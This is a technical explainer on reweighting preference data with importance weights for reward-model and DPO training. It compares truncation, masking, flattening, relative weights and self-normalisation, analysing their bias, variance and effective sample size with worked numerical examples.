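# Bias and variance when preference data are reweighted with truncated importance weights

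## What does it mean to reweight preference data?

Preference data record which of two responses to a prompt a judge preferred. Developers use them to train language models towards what people want, either by fitting a separate scoring model to the choices or by training the language model on them directly. The responses usually come from a different model than the one in training. Reweighting corrects for this by giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the model in training is more likely to write, so that an old dataset can be used in place of a new one collected from that model. Importance sampling gives the exact weights, but a few of them tend to be much larger than the rest, so practitioners cap them. This capping, called truncation, makes training more stable but the correction inexact.

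### Preference pairs and the losses built on them

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give a typical preference pair in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests apologizing politely and giving a reasonable explanation, and the other suggests claiming to be busy and letting the professor deal with it. The judge, either a person or another model, prefers the first. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ is the losing one.

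Judges are not perfectly consistent, so learning from their choices takes a model of how likely each choice was. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the chance of $y_1$ beating $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

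Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred about 88% of the time. The formula follows if the judge perceives each reward with independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the rewards.

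A reward model is a network $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, that tries to recover these rewards from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. A pair contributes almost nothing when the winner scores far above the loser, 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) when they tie, and more when the network has them the wrong way round. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write responses that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model at the start of this stage.

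Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the separate reward model. The penalised problem has a known solution: the best policy $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term would be very hard to compute, but it drops out of the gap between two responses. Putting the gap into the reward-model loss, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives

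$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $h_\theta(y)$ is positive when the model in training is more likely than the reference model to write $y$, and negative when it is less likely. The gradient of this loss already contains a factor that is larger for pairs the model ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues call this factor an importance weight, which is a little misleading because it measures how wrong the model is about a pair, not how likely the model is to write the two responses.

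### Fixed data and a moving model

Both losses average over $\mathcal{D}$, so each kind of response counts in proportion to how often the model that generated the data produced it. That model, or mixture of models, is the source policy $\mu$. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The target policy $\pi$ is the model whose responses the reweighted data should represent, usually the model being trained.

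In the textbook pipeline, developers sample both responses from the starting model, so $\mu$ and $\pi$ are equal until training changes $\pi$. Often they differ from the outset because developers reuse public datasets. When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fit a reference model to the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch. The DPO data in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, are even further from the model in training. For the reasoning model, the developers took each chosen response from Qwen3 32B and each rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B.

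As *WPO* (2024) points out, plain DPO gives equal weight in the loss to a pair that the current model might well have produced and a pair from a quite different distribution.

Whether that does harm depends on how flexible the learner is. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) examine a reward model that cannot match the judges on every response. Unweighted training makes such a model most accurate on the responses the source policy produces most often. As the language model moves away from the source policy, it relies on scores from regions where the reward model fits poorly. More data from the same source does not fix this, since even unlimited data lead to the best compromise for the wrong distribution. With unlimited data, a reward model able to match the judges on every response would not need weights.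 Collecting fresh pairs from the current model, with fresh labels, would solve the problem, but doing so at every step takes time and money, which makes reweighting the existing pairs appealing.

### The identity, and the weight of a pair

Let $f(y)$ be any quantity to be averaged over responses to a prompt, such as a loss. Its average under the target policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,f(y)$$

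$$= \sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w(y)\,f(y)], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

The second line only multiplies and divides by $\mu$. This turns an average over responses nobody has sampled into one over responses already in the dataset, each multiplied by its importance weight $w$. Owen (2018) explains in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that the average of $n$ weighted samples is unbiased for any $n$, as long as $\mu$ gives some probability to every response that contributes to the average under $\pi$. Language models meet this condition in theory because they assign every possible response a probability above zero, but a finite dataset may still lack some of these responses.

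A preference pair involves two responses and a label. Suppose the source policy writes the two independently and a judge picks the winner. The probability of the record is then the probability of the prompt, times that of each response, times that of the label. Dividing the target's version by the source's gives the pair weight:

$$W(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{P(x)\,\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(x)\,\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)} = w(y_w)\,w(y_l).$$

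The prompts cancel because they are the same in both cases. The label probability cancels if we assume that judges would choose between the two responses in the same way whichever model wrote them. A new panel of judges, or new instructions to the old one, would break that assumption and leave an extra factor in the weight. No judge compared the responses in the Olmo 3 pairs; the larger model's response was always labeled the winner. The formula does not cover that case, even with the right model in each denominator.

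Each response weight is itself a product. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so for a response of $T$ tokens

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before the $t$-th. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, note that this makes the weight very sensitive to small shifts in the token probabilities, the more so the longer the response.

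Reweighted training multiplies each pair's loss by $W$. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to DPO. It takes the reference model to be the source, so the same ratios $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ appear both inside the logarithm and in the weight. When another model wrote the data, the loss keeps $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the weight needs $\mu$. The weights also go out of date, since $\pi$ changes with every update. To keep the weighting exact, a reward model would have to be retrained after each update. Ackermann and colleagues rule this out because it takes too much compute, and retrain at intervals instead.

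### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The source policy generates them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the importance weights are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. A reward model scores A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. The judges always prefer A to the other two, but they also prefer C to B, so the reward model ranks B and C in the wrong order. When both responses in a pair are the same, either label is equally likely and the loss is 0.69 whichever is drawn.

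| Pair | Probability under source | Pair weight | Probability under target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| A, B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| A, C | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| B, B | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| B, C | 0.12 | 2.50 | 0.30 | 1.31 |
| C, C | 0.04 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

In every row, the source probability times the pair weight equals the target probability, so the weighted average loss over the source's pairs equals the plain average loss over the target's, 0.72. Without weights, the average loss over the source's pairs is 0.54. This makes the reward model look better than it is, because the pair it gets wrong makes up 12% of the source's pairs but 30% of the target's.

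### Bias, variance and effective sample size

Real datasets are samples, and an estimate from a sample can have two kinds of error. Let $I$ be the true target average and $\hat I$ an estimate of it.

The bias of an estimate $\hat I$ is its average over many datasets minus the true value $I$: $\text{Bias}(\hat I) = \mathbb{E}[\hat I] - I$.

Variance is how much the estimate scatters from one dataset to the next: $\text{Var}(\hat I) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat I - \mathbb{E}[\hat I])^2\big]$.

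Mean squared error combines them: $\text{MSE}(\hat I) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat I - I)^2\big] = \text{Bias}(\hat I)^2 + \text{Var}(\hat I)$.

In the example, the unweighted average has a bias of −0.18 however many pairs there are, and its variance is 0.13 divided by the number of pairs. Exact weights remove the bias but raise the variance about twelvefold, to 1.58 divided by the number of pairs. Ignoring the weights therefore gives the smaller mean squared error with 44 pairs or fewer, and using the exact weights does from 45 on. This tradeoff is the reason to consider a compromise between the two. The weights here are mild, and with more variable weights it can take far more pairs before exact weighting gives the smaller error.

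Effective sample size (ESS) expresses the loss of precision as a number of samples. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, describe the idea as the number of direct draws from the target that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted one. That number is rarely computable, so practitioners use a formula that needs only the weights:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

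Owen derives the effective sample size (ESS) from the variance of a weighted average. If values with equal variance $\sigma^2$ get fixed weights, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$, which is $\sigma^2/\text{ESS}$. The formula is an approximation here because the weights depend on the same responses as the values do. The ESS ranges from 1, when a single sample has all the weight, to the number of samples, when all weights are equal. With the proportions in the example, a thousand single responses have an ESS of about 613. A thousand pairs have an ESS of about 376, because each pair's weight is the product of two weights, and these products are more unequal than the single weights.

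### Five ways to tame the weights

Four common treatments replace the weights with other values. The last column of the table below shows the result of each for a sample of five A's, three B's and two C's, where responses A, B and C have weights 0.4, 1 and 2.5.

| Treatment | Rule | New weights for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | replace any weight above a cap $c$ with $c$ (here 2) | 0.4, 1, 2 |
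| Masking | set a weight to zero outside a permitted range (here 0.5 to 2) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Flattening | raise each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 (here 0.5) | 0.63, 1, 1.58 |
| Self-normalisation | divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the sample (here 10) | 0.04, 0.10, 0.25 |

The fifth, PPO clipping, is easy to confuse with truncation, since both put a limit on a probability ratio. It comes from proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each token it compares the current model's probability with that of the model that generated the batch, giving a ratio $\rho$, and maximises

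$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

Here $A$, the advantage, is how much better the outcome was than expected, "clip" forces the ratio into the stated range, and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Once the ratio of a token with positive advantage passes $1+\epsilon$, the expression is constant, so the token contributes no gradient. The same happens below $1-\epsilon$ when the advantage is negative. A token keeps its gradient if its ratio has moved in the wrong direction, which is down when the advantage is positive and up when it is negative. By contrast, a sample with a truncated weight still contributes a gradient, multiplied by the cap. The reinforcement learning objective in *Olmo 3* multiplies a truncated weight, which corrects for the mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model, by a PPO-clipped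 term, which handles the change in the model since it generated the batch.

Truncation leaves most weights unchanged, but it can still change the average loss considerably. In the table of pairs, a cap of 2 changes only two rows and lowers the weighted average loss from 0.72 to 0.52, which is below the unweighted average. Part of the drop occurs because the capped weights average 0.77 instead of 1, and dividing by 0.77 brings the loss back up to 0.68. This is an exact average over a distribution of pairs that differs from both the source and the target. This raises the question of what a model learns from preference data when the weights are no longer exact.

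## Why are exact weights so unequal, and what does truncating them cost?

The pair weights in the three-response example ranged from 0.16 to 6.25. Exact weights for real responses span a much wider range, because each is a product of ratios, one for every token.

### How the spread grows with length

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term for each token of the two responses. Sums of many small terms tend towards a normal distribution, which suggests a simple model: the logarithm of the pair weight $W$ is normal with variance $s^2$. Its mean is not free to vary. Importance weights always average 1 over the source policy's responses, because the target's probabilities add up to 1, and for a lognormal variable this puts the mean of $\log W$ at $-s^2/2$. The mean square weight follows:

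$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2] = \exp\!\big(2\cdot(-\tfrac{s^2}{2}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4s^2\big) = \exp(s^2).$$

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) shows that the ESS of $n$ samples is roughly $n$ divided by the mean square weight, so here it is about $n\exp(-s^2)$.

Suppose the log-ratios of the tokens are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, which means the two models typically differ by about 10% on a token's probability. Each token then adds 0.01 to the variance $s^2$. A pair of 100-token responses has 200 tokens, so $s^2 = 2$ and the ESS is 13.5% of the sample, which makes 10,000 such pairs as good as about 1,350 pairs drawn from the target. With 400-token responses, $s^2 = 8$ and the ESS falls to 0.03%, so 10,000 pairs are as good as about three.

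The weight is concentrated in very few pairs. At $s^2 = 2$, the median weight is 0.37, and the top 7.9% of pairs carry half the total weight. At $s^2 = 8$, the median is 0.018, and the top 0.23% carry half the total.

*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured the log-ratios of 217,454 whole responses while training Qwen3 models on mathematics, comparing the model in training with the slightly older version that had generated the batch. The standard deviation grew roughly as the square root of the length, as the statistical model predicts, but at about 0.03 per square-root token rather than 0.1. At that rate, a pair reaches $s^2 = 2$ at about 1,080 tokens per response and $s^2 = 8$ at about 4,330. Preference data from an unrelated model would probably show a larger gap, since these two versions were only a few updates apart.

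The tokens of a response are not independent, but Mao and colleagues point out that a central limit theorem for Markov chains covers dependent tokens. The normal shape fitted well within two standard deviations of the mean, with slightly heavier tails beyond. This leaves some doubt about the ESS figures, because the mean square depends on weights much further out. Mao and colleagues also treat the average log-ratio as zero, whereas exactly lognormal weights would need it to be $-s^2/2$. The lognormal model is best taken as a guide to scaling, and the percentages as illustrations.

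### How many pairs are enough?

An ESS of three in ten thousand makes the long pairs look useless. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, arrive at a less severe figure. They measure the distance between the two distributions by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log weight under the target, $D = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log W]$. Their result is that the sample size needed is roughly $\exp(D)$. More exactly, if $n = \exp(D+t)$ for some $t \ge 0$, the estimate $\hat I$ of a target average $I = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f]$ satisfies

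$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat I - I| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^2]}\,\Big(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_\pi(\log W > D + t/2)}\Big).$$

Conversely, if $n = \exp(D-t)$ with $t$ large enough, the estimate fails even for the constant function 1. The sample's weights will most likely average well below 1 because the sample lacks the pairs with large weights. Both halves of the result are informative only if $\log W$ stays close to its average under the target.

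In the lognormal model $D = s^2/2$, so $\exp(D)$ is about 3 pairs at $s^2 = 2$ and 55 at $s^2 = 8$. The mean squared weights are 7 and 2,981. The model also shows where the KL threshold comes from. $\log W$ averages $-s^2/2$ under the source policy and $+s^2/2$ under the target, which is $s$ standard deviations higher. The largest of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean, and this distance reaches $s$ when $n = \exp(s^2/2) = \exp(D)$. At about that size, a sample from the source starts to include pairs typical of the target.

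The ESS is a more pessimistic measure because it depends on the variance, which comes mostly from pairs that are rare even under the target. In the 400-token case, a typical pair from the target has a weight near $e^4$, or 55. The mean square comes mainly from weights near $e^{12}$, about 160,000, and only one source pair in 130 million has a weight that large. Most datasets contain no such pair, but the variance still includes the very large error that one would cause.

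Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, argues on these grounds that a small mean squared error is sufficient but not necessary for importance sampling to succeed. He compares the two requirements for normal distributions whose means differ by $m$, which is the lognormal model with $s = m$. For $m = 3.5$, the KL requirement is 217 samples and the mean-square requirement is about 10,000. The second figure is too low because he estimated the mean square from 100 million simulated draws, and too few of them fell about seven standard deviations out, where most of the mean square comes from. The closed formula in Sanz-Alonso and Wang gives a mean square of $\exp(12.25)$, which puts the requirement near 170,000.

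Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the standard error estimated from the sample can look reassuring even when the estimate is still badly wrong. In one of their examples, the source makes 100 choices between two options with probability 0.5 each, and the target makes them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, much like a 100-token response in a language of two tokens. Their formulas give a required sample size of around 3,700 based on the KL divergence and 2.8 million based on the variance. The estimated standard error stays fairly small from one draw to a million.

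Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove that if the sample size grows more slowly than the mean square of the weights, the estimate must fail for some bounded function. But their proof requires the variance of the weights under the target to be less than the square of their mean, and lognormal weights break that condition once $s^2$ exceeds 0.69. They suspect that the mean square matters beyond the cases they prove, and cite numerical evidence from high-dimensional problems.

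Neither number is an exact sample-size requirement. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make their error bounds tight, and at $s^2=8$ the log weight has a standard deviation of 2.8 around a mean of 4, so the threshold is very gradual. In the lognormal model, a sample of 55 long pairs usually covers only the range of weights that makes up about 23% of the target's probability. This coverage rises to 72% with 2,981 pairs and 97% with a million. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes the gap between the upper and lower bounds with a single necessary and sufficient condition. For a fixed difference per token, the number of pairs needed still grows exponentially with response length, and the choice between KL divergence and mean square changes only the exponent.

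### Ionides's truncated estimator

When more data are out of reach, the alternative is to change the weights. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, analysed the simplest change, truncation at a cap $c$:

$$\hat I_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min(w_i, c)\,f_i.$$

Its bias comes entirely from samples above the cap. Writing $(w-c)_+$ for the amount by which a weight exceeds the cap, and zero if it doesn't,

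$$\text{Bias}(\hat I_c) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(w-c)_+\,f\big].$$

If $f$ is a loss, which is never negative, truncation can only push the estimate down. The variance bound takes one line. Since $\min(w,c)$ is at most $c$ and also at most $w$, its square is at most $c\,w$, and therefore

$$\text{Var}(\hat I_c) \le \frac{c\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^2]}{n}.$$

This bound holds even when the exact weights have infinite variance. Ionides lets the cap grow with the sample size because, by the two formulas, the bias disappears if $c$ goes to infinity and the variance disappears if $c/n$ goes to zero. Any cap that grows without limit but more slowly than $n$ therefore gives an estimate that converges to the right answer.

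To choose how fast the cap should grow with $n$, Ionides supposes that the density of the weights falls off like $w^{-(\alpha+2)}$, with smaller $\alpha$ meaning a heavier tail. A cap of $c$ then gives a bias of order $c^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the exact weights have finite variance and the best possible mean squared error is of order $1/n$. A cap of $\sqrt n$ gives a squared bias of order $n^{-\alpha}$, which is smaller than $1/n$, so truncation doesn't increase the error at leading order and still reduces the variance a little. A lower cap such as $n^{0.25}$ risks losing the $1/n$ rate, because the squared bias shrinks too slowly when $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the exact weights have infinite variance and the best cap is of order $n^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, which is above $\sqrt n$. Ionides calls it slightly strange that the heaviest tails need the highest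 caps. This happens because so much of the quantity being estimated comes from the tail that lowering the cap increases the bias faster than it reduces the variance. A cap of $\sqrt n$ is no longer optimal in this case, but the estimate still converges. Since $\alpha$ isn't known in advance, $\sqrt n$ is a safe general choice.

Ionides tested this on a normal target with a narrower source. With 1,000 samples, the error of the exact weights grew without limit as the source narrowed, while a cap of $\sqrt n$ did nearly as well as the best cap chosen with full knowledge of the answer. With larger samples, a cap of $n^{0.25}$ did poorly because bias dominated, and $n^{0.75}$ removed too little variance. The low cap had the same problem in a model of cholera epidemics. Ionides also proposes choosing the cap from the data by estimating the squared bias and variance at each possible cap and taking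 the cap with the smallest sum. This method performed about as well as $\sqrt n$.

These rules assume weights that average 1. If the weights are known only up to a constant factor, the cap has to scale with them. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, 2017) therefore state the rule as $\sqrt n$ times the average weight. They object that this cap biases the largest weights downwards, and instead replace those weights with values from a fitted distribution.

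Truncation helps most when the exact estimate is unreliable, but Ionides notes that its bias is also hardest to estimate then, because the bias depends on the same rare samples. No choice of cap resolves this difficulty. If the truncated and exact estimates differ markedly, Ionides advises looking for a better source distribution.

### How much weight a cap removes

The bias formula is easier to use when split into two factors. The first is the removed weight, $R = \mathbb{E}_\mu[(W-c)_+]$, which is the share of the total weight that truncation takes away. The second is the average of $f$ over the removed weight, with each pair counted in proportion to its excess. The bias is $-R$ times this average. In the three-response example, a cap of 2 changes 16% of the pairs and removes 23% of the weight. The average loss over the removed weight is 0.85, and multiplying it by 0.23 gives about 0.20,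 the drop from 0.72 to 0.52.

In the lognormal model the removed weight has a closed form. With $\Phi$ for the normal distribution function,

$$R = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s^2/2 - \log c}{s}\right) - c\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-s^2/2-\log c}{s}\right).$$

The first term is the probability that a pair from the target has a weight above the cap. The $\Phi$ in the second term is the same probability for a pair from the source, or the share of the dataset that the cap affects. Multiplying this share by $c$ gives the weight those pairs keep.

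Capping the weights at $e$ (about 2.7) removes 29% of the total weight for 100-token responses and about 75% for 400-token responses. At 100 tokens, the pairs whose weights exceed the cap are 8% of the dataset but would be 50% of the target's pairs, and truncation reduces their weight to 21% of the original total. At 400 tokens, such pairs are only 4% of the dataset but would be 86% of the target's pairs, and truncation reduces their weight to 10% of the original total.

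The table adds a cap of 100, which is $\sqrt n$ for 10,000 pairs. Its last column gives the root mean squared error when estimating the constant 1 from 10,000 pairs.

| Tokens per response | Cap | Pairs capped | Weight removed | ESS as share of sample | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0 | 0 | 13.5% | 0.025 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 15% | 0.024 |
| 100 | $e$ | 7.9% | 29% | 44% | 0.29 |
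| 400 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.55 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.12% | 30% | 2.0% | 0.30 |
| 400 | $e$ | 3.9% | 75% | 14% | 0.75 |

A low cap greatly improves the ESS, but with this many pairs it increases the error. A cap of $e$ beats exact weights only in samples of fewer than about 70 pairs at 100 tokens, or up to about 5,300 pairs at 400 tokens. In larger samples, truncation adds more squared bias than it reduces variance, and more data will not remove that bias if the cap stays fixed. Rescaling the weights would remove the bias completely for the constant 1, but only partly for a loss that differs between capped and uncapped pairs.

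Even the $\sqrt n$ cap removes 30% of the weight from the long pairs by changing only about 12 pairs in 10,000. Lognormal tails decay faster than any power of $w$, so they fall under Ionides's easy case as $n$ grows, but 10,000 pairs is still far from that limit when $s^2=8$.

The share of pairs capped is therefore a poor guide to the bias, and can fall as the bias grows. With a cap of $e$, the share peaks at 7.9% when $s^2 = 2$, then falls towards zero as responses get longer, while the removed weight climbs towards 100%. Longer responses push the typical weight further below 1, so fewer pairs reach the cap, but the weights that are capped exceed it by far more. Someone who monitored only the share of capped pairs would wrongly conclude that a cap of $e$ caused less bias on the 400-token data.

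A fixed cap also gives shorter pairs a larger share of the total weight. Suppose half of a dataset consists of 100-token pairs and half of 400-token pairs. Exact weights give each half the same total. After truncation at $e$, the short pairs have 74% of the remaining weight.

Mao and colleagues found a related effect when they applied PPO clipping to the probability ratio of the whole response. With a fixed clipping range, longer responses fell outside the range more often. During training, the model's responses became extremely long, and much of the text was filler. They suggest that clipping may have removed the negative signal from long wrong answers. Widening the range with the square root of the response length made the share of clipped responses nearly equal across lengths. It also raised Qwen3-8B's average score on three mathematics benchmarks at the end of training from 46.1 to 49.0.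 A much wider fixed range brought no such gain, so clipping evenly across lengths seems to have mattered more than clipping less. On the 1.7B model, the benefit was small, and the best checkpoint with the fixed range scored slightly higher than the best with the widening range.

### Masking, flattening and relative weights

Other treatments differ in which weights they change. The table shows what five of them do to two small and two large weights. All five leave a weight of 1 unchanged.

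| Treatment | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation at 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Masking above 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattening, power 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Relative weight, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Smooth suppression | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Masking with only an upper limit treats small weights exactly as truncation does but discards the large ones. In the lognormal model with a limit of $e$, it removes 50% of the weight at 100 tokens and 86% at 400, against 29% and 75% for truncation. Its ESS is 43% at 100 tokens and 14% at 400, practically the same as for truncation. If large weights are merely noisy, masking therefore looks worse than truncation. The argument for masking has to be that extreme ratios are untrustworthy, for instance because they come from numerical errors.

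In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both treatments in reinforcement learning, as corrections for the same software mismatch that the *Olmo 3* developers handle with truncated weights. Without correction, training of Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed after about 300 steps. Most corrections delayed the collapse but made it more thorough when it came. Only truncating each token's own ratio prevented it. This may be because a single token's ratio doesn't compound with length, though weighting tokens separately introduces its own bias. Zhang and colleagues favour lowering the learning rate instead.

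Flattening changes every weight, raising small ones and lowering large ones. It preserves their order and sets no upper limit. In the lognormal model, a power $\eta$ multiplies the variance of $\log W$ by $\eta^2$, so a power of 0.5 gives 400-token pairs the same variance as 100-token pairs with exact weights and raises their ESS from 0.03% to 13.5%. However, flattening leaves the correction incomplete for every pair, including those whose exact weights were unproblematic.

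*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) makes the statistical case for partial weighting. With unlimited data, as with reward models, the choice between exact and equal weights depends on whether the fitted model can match the truth. For moderate samples, the best choice lies between the two, and Shimodaira selects it with an information criterion, which estimates how well the fitted model will predict. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for least-squares regression. Raising the weights to a smaller power typically gives a more stable fit that stays closer to the unweighted one, while a larger power corrects more but increases variance.

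Relative weights are a smoother relation of truncation. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, divide the target's probability by a mixture of the two distributions instead of by the source's alone:

$$w_\alpha = \frac{\pi}{\alpha\pi + (1-\alpha)\mu} = \frac{w}{\alpha w + 1 - \alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary weight, and with any larger $\alpha$ it cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. Small weights grow by a factor of at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, so the ratios among them hardly change, whereas flattening compresses small and large weights alike. Large weights end up close together just under the limit but stay in order, whereas truncation makes all weights above its limit equal. Yamada and colleagues intended relative weights for a different use, estimating the ratio from samples when neither probability is known. The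 accuracy of such an estimate depends on the largest value of the ratio, so a bounded ratio is easier to learn. Relative weights would be exact if the data came from the mixture, but they are biased, like the other modified weights, when the data come from the source alone.

Response length can enter the treatment itself. GSPO, a reinforcement learning method, takes the $T$-th root of the weight of a $T$-token response, which amounts to flattening with a power of $1/T$. In the example with a token spread of 0.1, most 400-token responses then get a weight within 1% of 1, so the correction has all but vanished. A power proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ would be enough to keep the spread constant. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, object that the $T$-th root makes the bias depend on length. Their alternative, the smooth suppression in the last row of the table, multiplies a power of the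 weight by a decaying exponential:

$$\phi(w) = w^{a}\,e^{\,b(1-w)}.$$

The table uses their values for responses with a positive advantage, $a=2$ and $b=3$. The function peaks at a weight of two thirds and falls to 0.07 at a weight of 2.5, so it acts like masking with a soft edge, though it also shrinks very small weights. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with it gave an average of 70.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 59.1% for GSPO. On the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base it scored 60.9%, level with the best rival method. Evidently a rule can train a model well even if it discards nearly all the pairs or responses with the largest weights, although it would estimate an average under the target very badly.

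## What changes when weights are divided by their sum?

In the three-response example, truncation lowered the average loss mostly because it reduced the total weight, and dividing the weights by their sum reversed that reduction. This rescaling, called self-normalisation, is also common with exact weights because it makes the variance of estimates much lower, though it adds a small bias.

### The self-normalised estimator

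For samples $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the source policy, the self-normalised estimate of a target average $I$ is

$$\hat I_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i f_i}{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

Dividing the weights by their sum makes the estimate a weighted average of the observed values, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them, whereas the plain weighted mean can fall outside that range. Any constant factor shared by all the weights cancels.

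As $n$ grows, the mean of $w_i f_i$ converges to $I$ and the mean weight converges to 1, so the ratio converges to $I$. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, note that this holds with probability one whenever the target average exists and the source covers the target. The estimate is still biased in finite samples, because its denominator is random and varies together with its numerator. When the weights have finite variance, expanding the ratio for large $n$ gives

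$$\text{Bias} \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2(f-I)\big], \qquad \text{Var} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2(f-I)^2\big].$$

The squared bias is of order $1/n^2$, so it is negligible next to the variance in large samples. For the pairs in the three-response example, the bias is about $-0.26/n$ and the variance is about $0.34/n$, compared with a variance of $1.58/n$ for exact weights without normalisation. With 100 pairs, the bias is about −0.003 and the standard error is about 0.06. By these formulas, self-normalised weights do better than the unweighted average from about 7 pairs on, whereas exact weights without normalisation need about 45. The formulas are rough for samples as small as 7, though.

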